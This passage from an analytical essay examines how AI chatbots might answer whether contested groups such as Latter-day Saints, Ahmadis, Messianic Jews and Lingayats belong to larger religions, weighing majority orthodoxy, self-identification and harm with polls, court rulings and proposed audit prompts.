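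A rule about a person's mother can't explain the second half, because it doesn't apply to a religious movement. That half needs a reason that concerns the religion itself, and Elon's remark suggests one. Messianic Jews hold the central belief of another existing religion, while the distinctive beliefs of Latter-day Saints and Ahmadis are their own. Elon's remark would also make Latter-day Saints Christians, since they too believe in Jesus. The reasoning fits early Christian history as well, because the first followers of Jesus were Jews when no separate Christian religion existed for them to join.

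A Sunni scholar would probably object that accepting a new prophet is how new religions begin. On this reasoning, a group can stay in its religion if it invents a doctrine but not if it borrows one from its neighbours. That distinction seems rather arbitrary, but a model could apply it consistently.

### Five principles tried on every case

The table shows what five more general principles would imply. The entries for academic classification are rough summaries, because scholars disagree with one another.

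| Principle | Latter-day Saints Christian? | Jehovah's Witnesses Christian? | Ahmadis Muslim? | Messianic Judaism a form of Judaism? | Lingayats who want separation Hindu? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the group | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Follow the majority | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Follow academic classification | Usually yes | Usually yes | Usually yes | Usually no | Disputed |
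| Follow the religion's own entry rule | Depends on the church | Depends on the church | Yes, if reciting the declaration of faith is enough | No, though members with a Jewish mother are Jews | No agreed rule |
| Do least harm | Probably yes | Probably yes | Yes, unless the label endangers the user | Unclear | Unclear |

**Following the group** appeals to people who want to protect minorities from larger neighbours, but Jews are also a small minority, and many of them see Messianic Judaism as an attempt to convert them. A model that accepted the Messianic claim would protect one minority's account of itself by overriding another's.

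A chatbot that follows the majority must decide whose majority counts. The Gospel Coalition recommends that AI platforms answer questions about each tradition from "the consensus of its adherents". To find the consensus among Christians, a chatbot must first decide whether Latter-day Saints are Christians. In practice this hardly matters, because there are too few Latter-day Saints to change what most Christians believe about the Trinity. But the choice of tradition matters a great deal for Lingayats, because the consensus might lean one way among adherents of Lingayatism and the other way among adherents of Hinduism.

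An evangelical might also dislike what this principle would have implied in the past. For *Heretik Sayılan Kiliselere Yapay Zekanın Bakış Açısı*, Aykıt (2024) asked ChatGPT 3.5 and Google's Gemini to list heretical groups in Christian history. In Turkish, ChatGPT included the Protestant Reformation, with a note that the Catholic Church at first regarded it as heresy and that Protestant churches later became mainstream.

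**Following academic classification** is the only one of the five principles that directly produces the hypothetical pattern. Aykıt, a historian of religions in Istanbul, found it odd that both chatbots listed Mormons as heretics, because his discipline classes them, along with Jehovah's Witnesses, as new religious movements. (He had asked for heretics, so the answers don't show which side either model takes by default, and both models are now old.) But classing a group as a new religious movement doesn't settle whether it is Christian, since a movement can be both.

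Scholars also often classify groups by what they say about themselves. A scholar who calls Ahmadis Muslims for that reason, but doesn't accept Messianic Jews' description of their religion as Judaism, needs to explain the difference. Academic classification can therefore depend heavily on one party to the dispute, which might trouble people who favour it because it seems independent of both.

Applying a religion's own entry rule strictly gives odd results. If valid baptism makes someone a Christian, as Catholics teach, then a Latter-day Saint who was baptised as a Lutheran baby is a Christian, but one baptised only as a Latter-day Saint is not, even if their beliefs are identical. The Jewish rule would make Rufeisen a Jew, which many people who oppose the Messianic claim would not accept. Critics of the Ahmadis would say that sincerely reciting the declaration of faith already implies that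 no prophet came after Muhammad.

The principle of doing least harm usually favours Ahmadis, because denying that they are Muslims supports people who persecute them. But if an Ahmadi in Lahore asks for help with a public notice, the safest text would leave out the word "Muslim", because Pakistani law forbids her to call herself one. The model would then be enforcing her exclusion by following a principle meant to protect her.

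In the Messianic case, both sides can point to harm. Pransky quotes an anti-missionary campaigner who wrote that Messianic believers "seek to destroy the Jewish nation", while Christianity Today's 2008 report mentions a recent bomb attack that severely injured a Messianic pastor's son. The attack is plainly the graver harm, but calling the movement Judaism wouldn't necessarily prevent another. A model designed to minimise offence would also tend to favour whoever complained most.

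### The Lingayat test

The Lingayats are the only group in the table about which a model that follows self-identification would answer differently from one that simply tends to include people. But it is hard to find out what the Lingayats want as a group.

Karnataka's government backed recognising Lingayats as a separate religion in 2018 on a panel's advice, according to Scroll.in's *Karnataka accepts panel’s recommendation to recognise Lingayat community as a separate religion*. The All India Veerashaiva Lingayat Mahasabha, a long-established community organisation, rejected the proposed minority status four days later, as BOOM's *Who Are the Lingayats* (2018) reports. ("Veerashaiva" is another spelling of "Virashaiva".) By September 2025 it was saying that Lingayats do not belong to Hinduism. A rival body, the Jagatika Lingayat Mahasabha, welcomed this but insisted that Lingayats were not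 Veerashaivas either, according to Deccan Herald's *Karnataka*. The older organisation's president, Eshwar Khandre, says that the two are one community, in The New Indian Express' *‘Veerashaiva and Lingayat are one, cannot be divided’*.

The people involved therefore disagree about both whether to leave Hinduism and who would be leaving. According to an earlier Deccan Herald article, some who oppose a separate Lingayat religion would accept one that included Veerashaivas.

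The word "Hindu" has more than one meaning. M. B. Patil, a state minister who campaigns for separate recognition of Lingayats, said in a speech that "all Indians are Hindus" and then compared Lingayats with Jains, Sikhs and Buddhists, according to *Lingayats divided along sub-caste lines must introspect, says Minister MB Patil* (The New Indian Express). He seems to have meant "Hindu" in a broad cultural sense. A chatbot that said only "Lingayats are Hindus" could be agreeing with him or contradicting him, depending on which sense applied.

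An auditor can avoid most of these problems by asking about individuals. Karnataka's 2025 caste survey provides a realistic setting. The Bharatiya Janata Party, which governs nationally, urged people of every caste and community to enter their religion as "Hindu", according to Sakshi Post's *Karnataka BJP urges people to write 'Hindu' in religion column*. Siddaramaiah, then the state's chief minister, said officials would record whatever people reported, according to Sakshi Post's *Demand of separate religion for Lingayat community sparks row*. A test prompt could describe a woman who entered "Lingayat" and says she is not a Hindu, then ask whether she is one. A second prompt could ask the same about her sister, who entered "Hindu".

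A model that follows self-identification should say no about the first sister and yes about the second. An inclusive model and a model that follows the majority of Hindu organisations should both say yes about each sister. But the inclusive model would say that Latter-day Saints are Christians, and the majority-following model would say they are not.

A chatbot that was inclusive by default would tell the first sister that she belongs to a religion she has explicitly rejected. Few people who defend inclusion on grounds of respect would want that. The default still has some appeal, since the chatbot would seldom tell people that they don't belong.

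### Differences that a principle can explain

The distinction between Jewish people and Judaism has a clear basis in Jewish law, so a model that draws it is not being inconsistent. The hypothetical pattern about religions could also be justified, either by academic classification or by the idea that Messianic Jews hold another religion's central belief. But three answers aren't enough to show that the model is using either standard. It would also have to apply the same standard to groups outside the original questions.

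A rule based on recognition by an established community would not justify the pattern. It explains fairly well why Israel's court accepted Reform converts and rejected the Beresfords, because established Jewish movements recognise only the converts. But hardly any Muslim body outside the Ahmadi movement recognises Ahmadis as Muslims, so a model that used this rule would have to exclude them too.

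A model that called Latter-day Saints Christian but said Jehovah's Witnesses were not would be harder to defend. Under all five principles in the table, the two groups generally get the same answer. The Witnesses' poor reputation might explain the difference but would not justify it. Auditors have some reason to check for it, because models disfavoured the Witnesses much more consistently than the Latter-day Saints in the conversion study by Israelsen and colleagues.

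A model that accepted Latter-day Saints as Christians but rejected Ahmadis as Muslims would be a less certain case. Muslim bodies are more united against the Ahmadi claim than Christians are against the Latter-day Saint one, and someone could reasonably think that near-unanimity should count. But the model could also give these answers because a state backs the objection to Ahmadis with its criminal law. Near-unanimity would be a poor explanation if the model rejected Ahmadis in Urdu and accepted them in English, because Muslim opinion doesn't change with the user's language.

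An auditor could test for the effect of publicity by describing imaginary groups instead of naming real ones. One such group might keep all the practices of an established religion but believe that its own founder was a later, lesser prophet. The auditor could describe the other cases in the same way, with invented names, places and dates so that the model is less likely to identify the real groups. If the model classifies the imaginary counterpart of the Ahmadis as part of the religion but excludes Ahmadis when they are named, its answer probably depends on what people have written about them.

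Less prominent real groups offer a similar test. In July 2026 thousands of people gathered in Punjab to demand a separate census column for the Ravidassia identity, according to The Tribune's *Census politics revives Punjab's Ad-Dharm legacy* (2026). Like the Lingayats who want separation, they are asking the state to stop counting them under a larger religion. Their claim is probably discussed in far less English text than the Lingayats' claim. If a model called a self-declared Lingayat a non-Hindu because she said so, but classified a self-declared Ravidassia as Hindu or Sikh, the most likely explanation would be the difference in publicity between the two claims.

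## The case for following the majority's religious bodies

A developer could have a chatbot follow majority orthodoxy on who belongs to a religion. The chatbot would then deny that Latter-day Saints are Christians, that Ahmadis are Muslims, and that Messianic Judaism is a form of Judaism. The case for this default rests on the meaning of religious names, a community's right to define itself, and the risk of misleading the user.

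### The argument from meaning

The argument about language has four premises:

1. A religious name means whatever the community that uses it has settled that it means.
2. For the name "Christian", that community is the body of Christians.
3. The organisations that represent most Christians are the best evidence of what Christians have settled.
4. Those organisations do not count Latter-day Saints as Christians.

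If all four are true, a chatbot that calls Latter-day Saints Christians is misusing a word.

The obvious objection is that people outside the churches also use the word "Christian", as do churchgoers who have never read a doctrinal ruling. *Mormonism Not a Christian Religion* (Heimlich, 2007) reports a poll by the Pew Research Center, an American research institute, in which 52% of the public said that Mormonism is a Christian religion and 31% said it is not. If ordinary use fixes the meaning, "Christian" includes Latter-day Saints in American English, so the argument meant to exclude them supports their claim to the word.

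A defender can reply that ordinary speakers often leave the meaning of a word to experts. The philosopher Hilary Putnam could not tell an elm from a beech, but he argued that "elm" still meant elm when he said it, because other people could tell the trees apart. In the same way, someone who calls Latter-day Saints Christians might be making a mistake that a theologian could correct. This argument works well for "Catholic" and for technical terms such as "transubstantiation", but less well for "Christian", because bishops and scholars of religion are both experts on the subject and, unlike botanists classifying elms, tend to give different answers. The defender therefore needs a separate reason to prefer the bishops.

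It is also difficult to treat religious organisations as evidence of a settled meaning, because they usually rule on narrower matters. In 2001, for example, the Vatican ruled on the validity of Latter-day Saint baptism. Catholic teaching says a valid baptism requires water, the right words, a minister who intends to do what the Church does, and a recipient with the right disposition. Ladaria had no objection to the water, but he thought Latter-day Saint beliefs about God undermined the other three requirements. In his view, the words only appeared to match, the ministers could not have the required intention, and recipients who had learned the same doctrine would not have the required disposition.

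But rejecting the Trinity was not enough to reach this result. Ladaria says the Church had tended to accept baptisms by Arians, whose view of the Son the Nicene Creed condemned. He therefore had to argue that Latter-day Saint teaching isn't a heresy within Christian doctrine, because it has "a completely different matrix". A chatbot would misreport the ruling if it gave the rejection of the Trinity as the only reason.

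Before 2001, Catholic practice leaned toward treating Latter-day Saints as Christians. Ladaria explains that officials handled their cases under an 1868 decision about isolated Christian communities in Japan. Under that decision, officials were to consider people Christians when the validity of their baptism was in doubt. In 1990, a chatbot that followed the largest Christian church would have had some grounds for saying that Latter-day Saints are Christians.

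### The argument from self-definition

People who defend minorities often say that a group has the right to describe itself. The argument from self-definition extends this right to the majority. A community can't say who belongs to it without also saying who doesn't, so a Jewish community that excludes Messianic believers is describing itself, just as the believers are when they call their faith Judaism. On this view, a chatbot that follows the majority's religious body also respects self-description.

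Groups that object to being excluded also exclude others. Gordon B. Hinckley, then president of The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, said in 1998 that there was no such thing as a "Mormon fundamentalist", because the polygamous groups known by that name did not belong to his church. A Latter-day Saint who thinks a chatbot should respect that statement has some reason to accept that Baptists may also say who shares their religion.

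This case is weakest in assuming that a religion's majority forms a single community with the authority to decide who belongs. The Southern Baptist Convention can say who is a Southern Baptist, and a chatbot should follow it on that. But nobody governs Christianity as a whole, so a denomination that refuses someone membership can't also decide that she isn't a Christian.

A defender could reply that some religions are much closer to being a single community than others. Jews regard themselves as a people and have long-established procedures for admitting converts. Jewish movements dispute one another's conversions, but they agree in refusing to recognise Messianic Judaism. The argument from self-definition is therefore considerably stronger when Jews exclude Messianic Judaism than when Christians exclude Latter-day Saints.

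Islam is harder to classify because its worldwide community, the *umma*, has no office that admits or expels people. After riots against Ahmadis in 1953, a Pakistani court of inquiry under the judge Muhammad Munir asked religious scholars to define a Muslim. Siddiq (1995), in *Enforced Apostasy*, a law article that defends the Ahmadis, quotes the inquiry's conclusion that "no two learned divines are agreed" on the question. Adopting any one scholar's definition would have made the judges unbelievers by the definitions of all the others.

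The inquiry's finding doesn't show that the exclusion of Ahmadis was unsettled. People can agree that a particular group is outside their religion without agreeing on a definition of the religion, much as they can agree that a dolphin isn't a fish without being able to define a fish. But a chatbot that followed such an agreement would have only a list of excluded groups, with no principle for judging a new one.

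### The argument from clarity

The third argument is that a chatbot should withhold a religion's name from a group if using it would mislead users. People who hear the name assume that the group holds the religion's usual teachings. If the group rejects a teaching that most adherents consider essential, the name alone will give some users a false belief.

Jewish organisations such as Jews for Judaism, which was set up to counter missionaries, object in particular to what they regard as disguise in Messianic missionary work. A Messianic congregation may call its leader a rabbi and its building a synagogue, and present faith in Jesus as the fulfilment of Judaism. The critics worry most about people who know too little about Judaism to notice the difference. A user who has just moved to a new city might ask a chatbot for a synagogue to attend on Friday evening. If the chatbot listed a Messianic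 congregation without comment, the user would have good reason to complain.

Messianic believers could answer that the word "Messianic" tells people what to expect, but a newcomer might not realise that it refers to Jesus, because hope for a messiah is a traditional Jewish belief. The chatbot could prevent this misunderstanding by adding that the congregation believes Jesus is the messiah, without judging whether the congregation is Jewish. Clarity is therefore a good reason to tell users about the difference, but not to withhold the name unless the format leaves no room for an explanation.

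Exclusion can also mislead people. Suppose a hospital volunteer asks whether a Latter-day Saint patient is a Christian, and the chatbot says no. The volunteer might wrongly conclude that the patient would not want anyone to pray with him in the name of Jesus. Which answer is clearer depends on what the user already assumes and how they will use the answer.

### The AI Christian Benchmark

The Gospel Coalition, an American evangelical organisation, made a practical proposal of this kind in its AI Christian Benchmark, published in September 2025. Seven Christian scholars graded seven AI platforms on seven questions that people had often typed into Google, including "Did Jesus rise from the dead?" and "Is the Bible reliable?" The testers used the free versions and gave no information about who was asking.

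The scholars marked the answers by hand out of 100. A score of 65 or above meant an answer broadly reflected the Christianity of the Nicene Creed, and 80 or above meant it also reflected the organisation's own statement of faith and other historic Protestant confessions. According to The Gospel Coalition's summary, DeepSeek R1 and Perplexity had the highest overall scores, with 64 each, one point short of the Nicene threshold. Meta's Llama 3.7 had the lowest, with 40.

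The organisation blames the developers' alignment teams, who handle post-training, and argues that nothing else could explain such different scores from such similar technology. That seems too confident, since companies choose their own training text and Perplexity also draws on web searches. Its complaint about the answers is easier to check. Several platforms answered "Who is Jesus?" with Christian, Muslim, Jewish and secular views at roughly equal length, although the testers had wanted mainly the Christian one.

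The Gospel Coalition recommends that a platform answer each religious question from the consensus of the relevant tradition's adherents, then ask whether the user wanted another tradition's perspective. This is sensible for "What is the gospel?" because the user clearly has one tradition in mind. But "Are Latter-day Saints Christians?" involves two traditions. A model that answers from the Christian consensus will probably say no, and one that answers from the Latter-day Saint consensus will certainly say yes, so the answer depends on which tradition's consensus the model uses.

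Even if a model chooses Christianity as the religion to follow, it needs a definition of who counts as a Christian, and a neutral one is hard to write, as the benchmark's scale shows. About half the world's Christians are Catholics, but an answer that followed Catholic teaching on salvation could pass the Nicene mark and still score below 80, because the highest scores require agreement with Protestant confessions. That standard is reasonable for an evangelical organisation checking whether AI represents its own faith, but it isn't the consensus of Christians.

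The same report also warns that a language model "mistakes the common for the true and the frequent for the valid", and cites the abolition of slavery and Galileo's astronomy as cases in which a minority was right. This needn't contradict the recommendation, because what most Christians believe can be good evidence of what Christianity teaches, whether or not the teaching is true. But to conclude that Latter-day Saints aren't Christian, one must also assume that a group outside the consensus is outside the religion.

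### Which majority?

Pollsters also have to decide who counts as an adherent, and they usually go by how people describe themselves. In *Research group sees Catholics, Baptists and Mormons as Christians*, Brumley (2018) interviewed Gregory Smith, who led Pew's surveys of religion in the United States. Some readers had told Smith that only people who attend Mass every week are real Catholics, while others insisted that anyone baptised a Catholic is one, even a person who denies it. Pew accepts the identity people give. Baptist Press thought it significant that Pew's 2007 poll counted people as evangelicals simply because they described themselves that way.

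A defender of majority rule who cites these polls therefore relies on self-identification to establish the majority, but refuses to accept it from Latter-day Saints. Defenders may be able to justify this difference, but they need to give an argument for it.

The answer also depends on which Christians are polled. The table combines the 2007 figures from Heimlich and from Pew Research Center's *Glenn Beck, Christians and Mormons* with 2011 figures from Liu (2011), in *Views of the Mormon Religion*. The last row comes from a survey of American Protestant pastors by LifeWay Research, a Southern Baptist organisation, as reported by ChurchLeaders.

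| People surveyed | Christian | Not Christian |
|---|---|---|
| All Catholics, 2007 | 52% | 29% |
| All Protestants, 2007 | 49% | 34% |
| White evangelicals, 2007 | 40% | 45% |
| College graduates, 2011 | 59% | 30% |
| White evangelicals, 2011 | 39% | 47% |
| Protestant pastors | 17% | About 74% |

A chatbot that said "most Christians do not consider Mormons Christian" would have been wrong about American Christians in 2007. The same claim about "most Protestant pastors" would have been much better supported. Catholics considered Latter-day Saints Christian by 52% to 29%, six years after the Vatican had declared their baptism invalid. White evangelicals who went to church at least weekly were more likely than white evangelicals overall to say that Mormons are not Christian. The figures are old and cover only the United States, so they don't show what Christians worldwide think today.

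Liu's figures give only slight support to the idea that the clergy are better informed and that the public would agree with them if it knew what Latter-day Saints teach. Of those who said they knew at least something about Mormonism, 35% said it was not Christian, compared with 29% of those who said they knew little or nothing. Knowing a Mormon made a similarly small difference. But people rated their own knowledge, and some who felt well informed may never have heard of the doctrine that concerns the pastors.

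Muslim opinion on Ahmadis is clear in some countries but not in others. In a 2011 poll, two-thirds of Pakistani Muslims said Ahmadis are not Muslims, 7% accepted them as Muslims and 26% gave no opinion (Pew Research Center, 2013). But Pew Research Center's *The World's Muslims* reports that 40% of Muslims in Bangladesh accepted them, and that most in Malaysia and Thailand had not heard of Ahmadis or did not know how to answer.

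*In Pakistan, most say Ahmadis are not Muslim*, a post on a Lahore Ahmadi blog, points out that Pakistanis must declare that Ahmadis are not Muslims in order to register as Muslims for an identity card or passport. The third of respondents who did not reject Ahmadis in the poll must therefore have rejected them on a form. If only people who sign the declaration count as adherents, the consensus is unanimous, because the requirement excludes anyone who would openly disagree.

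Popular majorities also exclude groups that few people would want a chatbot to exclude. The same Pew study found that 52% of Muslims in Egypt and 51% in Morocco said that Shias are not Muslims. In contrast, 82% of Sunnis in Iraq and 77% in Lebanon, where many Sunnis and Shias live side by side, said that Shias are Muslims. A chatbot that followed local opinion would therefore count Shias as Muslims in Iraq and Lebanon but not in Egypt or Morocco.

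A defender can avoid this result by following religious authorities instead of polls. In 2005 about 200 Muslim scholars from some 50 countries endorsed the Amman Message, which recognises the main Sunni and Shia schools of law and forbids calling their followers apostates. These scholars were more inclusive than the Egyptian public, whereas American pastors were less inclusive than the American public. A default that consistently followed religious authorities would accept Shias and exclude Ahmadis and Latter-day Saints. That default is coherent, but where many members disagree with their leaders, the developer can't defend it as the view of most believers.

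### When exclusion carries a penalty

Pakistan's criminal law enforces the exclusion of Ahmadis. In 1953, the government resisted a demand to declare them non-Muslims and jailed clerics who had incited riots. After new riots in 1974, Prime Minister Zulfikar Ali Bhutto gave in to the demand. Siddiq describes how a mob in Gujranwala stoned six Ahmadi men to death that year when they refused to renounce their faith. Parliament then amended the constitution to classify as non-Muslim anyone who does not accept the absolute finality of Muhammad's prophethood, or who recognises a later claimant as a prophet or even a religious reformer. The word "reformer" extended the amendment to the Lahore branch.

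The amendment did not make it a crime to be an Ahmadi. According to an Ahmadi lawyer whom Siddiq interviewed, the community's leader chose not to challenge it in court because Ahmadis could put up with the label as long as they could practise their faith as Islam. This is some evidence that a label can exist without a penalty. But the label soon came with one, because rules introduced in 1978 let Ahmadis vote only if they registered as non-Muslims, which many saw as denying their own religion.

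On 26 April 1984 the military government of General Zia-ul-Haq issued Ordinance XX, which made it a crime for Ahmadis to pose as Muslims or call their faith Islam, punishable by up to three years in prison. Siddiq writes that Ahmadis could no longer use the greeting "peace be unto you", recite the Quran aloud or put the Muslim declaration of faith on a gravestone. According to a lawyer he cites, more than 2,300 cases under the ordinance were pending by late 1994.

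The most important court case began with a complaint that men were wearing badges with the declaration of faith in a bazaar, according to Minor Matters' *Zaheeruddin v. State*. In July 1993 Pakistan's Supreme Court upheld the ordinance by four votes to one. The majority used a version of the argument from clarity, holding that Ahmadis who present themselves as Muslims deceive the public. Daily Times recounts that the majority compared Islamic terms to a brand, saying the Coca-Cola Company would not let anyone else sell a drink in bottles with its name on them. Bitter Winter, a magazine strongly critical of the ruling, says the court in effect made the Muslim community the owner of the word "Muslim".

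Even if one accepts the comparison with a brand, it doesn't justify the ordinance. Trademark law protects buyers who might not know whose product they are getting. A man who says "I am an Ahmadi Muslim" tells his listener exactly which group he belongs to, yet the ordinance makes his statement a crime. It also leaves him no lawful way to say sincerely what he believes his religion is.

A defender of majority rule can reject all this without giving up the main argument. When the Vatican refuses to recognise a baptism, it regulates its own sacraments and punishes nobody. Ladaria mentions that Catholics and Mormons often work together for the common good. A community's right to define itself lets it decide whom to admit, but not what outsiders may call themselves. Someone can therefore believe both that Ahmadis are not Muslims and that Ordinance XX is a serious injustice. The Express Tribune's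 *Bigotry towards minorities defames entire nation* reports that Pakistan's Supreme Court drew a related distinction in 2022, when it said that the constitution had declared Ahmadis non-Muslims but had not disowned them as citizens.

The separation is harder for a chatbot to maintain because Pakistan has tried to control how online services classify Ahmadis. In December 2020 the country's telecommunications regulator sent notices to Google and Wikipedia, according to Dawn's *PTA issues notices to Google, Wikipedia for 'disseminating sacrilegious content'* (2020). The regulator objected to Google's search results for "present khalifa of Islam" and to an Ahmadi edition of the Quran in Google's app store. It also objected to Wikipedia articles that portrayed Mirza Masroor Ahmad, the head of the larger Ahmadi branch, as a Muslim. It threatened further action under Pakistan's cybercrime law if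 the companies did not remove the material.

It also pursued Ahmadis abroad. The same month, it gave the people behind trueislam.com, a US-based Ahmadi website, 24 hours to take the site down or face prosecution and fines, according to one of them quoted in the International Commission of Jurists' *Pakistan*.

A chatbot that followed Sunni authorities by default would give the regulator much of what it wanted, even if the regulator never sent the developer a notice. This doesn't prove the default wrong, since a persecuting government can share a correct view. But if a widely used chatbot said that Ahmadis are not Muslims, its answer could help people who want to report an Ahmadi neighbour to the police, whatever the developer intended. The potential harm is far greater than when a chatbot tells an American that Mormons are not Christians, so the developer would need a stronger reason to have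 the chatbot say so in its own voice.

A developer who accepted the majority argument could at least show that the model was following religious authorities and not the Pakistani state. Sunni teaching on the finality of prophethood is the same in London as in Lahore, so the model should give the same answer in both places. If it excluded Ahmadis only for users in Pakistan, or began to do so after a notice from the regulator, religious teaching could not explain the difference.

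## The case for following the group's own claim

A chatbot could instead accept what each group, such as Latter-day Saints, Ahmadis or Messianic Jews, says about its own religious identity. People who favour this default can argue that believers know themselves best, that outsiders have no standing to rule on doctrine, that mistakes in one direction do more harm than mistakes in the other, and that censuses and surveys already rely on self-identification.

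### What believers know about themselves

The argument from knowledge is that belonging to a religion depends on what a person is committed to, and people know their own commitments better than anyone else does. A woman's statement that she is a Christian is therefore the best available evidence that she is one, and a chatbot should accept it unless it has reason to think she is lying or confused.

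People can deceive themselves, but a chatbot that has read one paragraph from a stranger has too little information to correct her. The doubtful step is the claim that belonging is a matter of commitment. Justin Collings and Hal Boyd, two administrators at Brigham Young University, defend something like it in an essay excerpted in TaxProf Blog's *Are Latter-day Saints Christians?* Latter-day Saints vow each week, as they take the sacrament, that they are willing to take upon themselves the name of Jesus Christ. Collings and Boyd argue that Latter-day Saints would be denying that pledge if they stopped calling themselves Christians. On this account, using the name is part of a commitment that nobody else can withdraw for them.

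But a religious name may also describe a relation to other people. A man who says he is married to Anna knows his own devotion better than anyone, yet his statement is false unless Anna consented and a registrar recorded the marriage. An Ahmadi's word is strong evidence that he is a Muslim if "Muslim" means a person who submits to God and follows Muhammad, but other Muslims have some say if it means a member of the worldwide Muslim community. The Jewish rule of descent doesn't require commitment at all, since it also covers people who never find out that they are Jews.

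The argument also doesn't establish who counts as Christian. A Latter-day Saint is the best authority on what she thinks about the Father and the Son, but she can't determine what the word "Christian" requires by examining her own beliefs.

### An Ahmadi argument from scripture

Farhan Iqbal, a missionary of the Ahmadiyya Muslim Community in Canada, makes the case on Islamic grounds. He is answering young Pakistanis who say on social media that Ahmadis are not Muslims. Some cite the consensus of Muslims, some cite the Pakistani parliament's 1974 decision, and some give no reason. Iqbal replies that only God has the authority to declare anyone a non-Muslim, so neither a consensus nor a parliament can do it.

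Iqbal starts from a verse of the Quran (49:15 in the numbering Ahmadis use, 49:14 in most editions). Some desert Arabs say "We believe", and God tells Muhammad to answer that they do not believe yet but may say they have accepted Islam. Iqbal concludes that people may call themselves Muslims even when their faith is incomplete. He also cites hadith, the reports of what Muhammad said and did. For a census in Medina, Muhammad asked for the names of everyone who professed Islam, and his companions listed 1,500 men. Iqbal points out that nobody asked those men what they believed about the finality of prophethood. In another report, Muhammad says that whoever prays as Muslims pray, faces the same direction and eats the meat they slaughter is a Muslim.

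The last report counters the charge that Ahmadis only pose as Muslims. Usama bin Zaid, one of Muhammad's companions, killed an opponent in battle just after the man said "There is no god but Allah". Usama said the man had spoken out of fear. Muhammad asked him whether he had torn the man's heart open to find out, and kept repeating the question.

Iqbal takes these reports from collections that his Sunni opponents also accept. But his rule relies on more than self-identification. Only one of the five questions he lists for Ahmadis is whether they call themselves Muslims. The others are whether they recite the declaration of faith, pray as other Muslims do, face the same way in prayer and eat halal meat. The verse about the desert Arabs counts against the argument from knowledge, since God tells them that they are wrong about their own belief and still lets them call themselves Muslims. Iqbal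 is in effect proposing a test of public signs, with a ban on asking whether sincere belief lies behind them. A model could apply that test without any theory about self-knowledge.

A Sunni scholar would probably reply that none of the men in these reports followed a later prophet. He might cite Musaylima, who claimed to be a prophet in Muhammad's lifetime. The first caliph, Abu Bakr, fought Musaylima's followers as apostates, though Ahmadis generally answer that he fought them as rebels. Iqbal's starting point is also a problem for a chatbot, because if only God can declare who is a Muslim, a chatbot has no more authority to say that Ahmadis are Muslims than to say they aren't. Iqbal seems to avoid this by treating the public signs as enough for human purposes.

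### Outsiders and doctrine

The argument from incompetence does not depend on what believers know. It runs as follows:

1. Anyone who denies a group's claim to a religious name has to judge its doctrine.
2. Outsiders, such as courts and chatbots, have no standing to judge doctrine.
3. Outsiders should therefore not deny the claim.

Even if a chatbot shouldn't deny the claim, it doesn't follow that it should say "yes", as some people want, because an outsider who says that Latter-day Saint teaching *is* Christian is also judging doctrine. Two well-known court cases are relevant because the judges in each refused to decide a religious question but still had to decide who won.

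The American case is the Supreme Court's *Thomas v. Review Board of the Indiana Employment Security Division* (1981). Thomas, a Jehovah's Witness, worked in an Indiana foundry that made sheet steel. When his employer closed the foundry and moved him to a department that made turrets for tanks, he asked to be laid off, and quit when the company refused. Another Witness at the plant had told him that the work was not "unscriptural". Indiana's highest court denied him unemployment benefits by three votes to two. It thought he had made a "personal philosophical choice", and it seems to have given weight to the other Witness's view that the job was acceptable.

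The Supreme Court reversed that decision. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that "Courts are not arbiters of scriptural interpretation" and that judges should ask only whether Thomas quit because of an honest conviction that his religion forbade the work, not which of the two Witnesses had understood their faith correctly. Thomas had drawn a line between making steel and making turrets, and Burger wrote that it was not the Court's place to call that line unreasonable.

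Thomas won because the Court accepted his own account of his belief for the purpose of paying him benefits. The Court did not find that the Witnesses' religion forbids turret work, and his friend remained free to think otherwise. The case therefore supports treating a believer's word as decisive in a practical matter that concerns the believer, and silence about the doctrine. (Nobody disputed that Thomas was a Witness, so the Court did not have a membership question before it.)

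In the European Court of Human Rights case *İzzettin Doğan and Others v. Turkey* (available on BAILII), the applicants were Alevis, members of Turkey's second-largest faith. Alevis hold their main ceremony, the *cem*, in meeting houses called *cemevis* rather than in mosques. The state paid for mosques' electricity and employed Sunni clergy, and the applicants wanted comparable services for their own worship. The Turkish authorities refused, saying that the Alevi faith was neither a separate religion nor a branch of Islam but resembled a Sufi order, one of the mystical brotherhoods within Islam. A 1925 law had closed those orders' houses and banned their leaders' titles, including *dede*, the title of Alevi leaders.

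Turkey thus placed the Alevis inside the majority's religion on terms the applicants rejected. The government nevertheless told the court that it did not define the Alevi faith and relied on the applicants' own description, a "Sufi and rational interpretation and practice of Islam". From that description it concluded that the rules of Islam should decide where the faith belonged. A chatbot could do much the same by taking one sentence from a group's website and drawing conclusions the group has never accepted.

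Yildirim (2016) reports that in April 2016 the court's Grand Chamber found a violation of religious freedom by 12 votes to 5 and discrimination by 16 votes to 1. The judges declined to express an opinion on what they called a sensitive debate in Muslim theology. They used the phrase "Alevi faith" only to mean that the European Convention's protection of religion applied.

But they also went further than the American court. According to a summary by the American Society of International Law (ASIL), they held that "only the highest spiritual authorities" of a religious community could determine which faith it belonged to. LawEuro's *Freedom of thought, conscience and religion (Article 9)*, an overview of the case law, presents this as a corollary of the state's duty to be neutral. The principle goes beyond silence, because it gives the decision to the group. But it assumes that everyone knows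 who makes up the community. A Sunni authority could invoke the same principle to declare, as a leader of the Muslim community, that Ahmadis are outside it.

Both courts were limiting what a government may do, and a chatbot is not a government and can't refuse anyone a pension or close a meeting house. It may also know more about the Council of Nicaea than most judges do, so the argument has to rest on its lack of standing to judge doctrine, not on ignorance. The comparison still has some force because a general-purpose model, like a state, serves people of every faith, many of whom did not choose it for its theology. At most, the two cases support the view that a model should take believers at their word when it helps them with their own affairs, and should avoid ruling on doctrine. Neither case establishes that a model should answer "yes" to the direct question "Are Ahmadis Muslims?"

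### Unequal harm

A defender can accept that the model might be wrong and ask which mistake would be worse. Suppose *p* is the probability that the group's claim is right, *E* the harm of wrongly excluding the group and *I* the harm of wrongly including it. The expected harm of excluding is *pE*, and that of including is (1 − *p*)*I*. Including does less expected harm whenever

*p* > *I* / (*E* + *I*)

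If wrongly excluding a group is nine times as bad as wrongly including it, a model should side with the group whenever the probability that the group is right exceeds 0.1. A model that was 80% sure the excluding bodies were right should still side with the group, because that leaves a 20% chance that the group is right.

The case for a large *E* is that a small group depends more on how others classify it. Irene Glasse, a pagan religious professional and former Marine, told the Associated Press that leaving her religion off an official list "erases us". Catholics would hardly notice if a chatbot called one more small church Christian. Being called Muslims matters far more to Ahmadis, because people who deny that they are Muslims have jailed and killed them.

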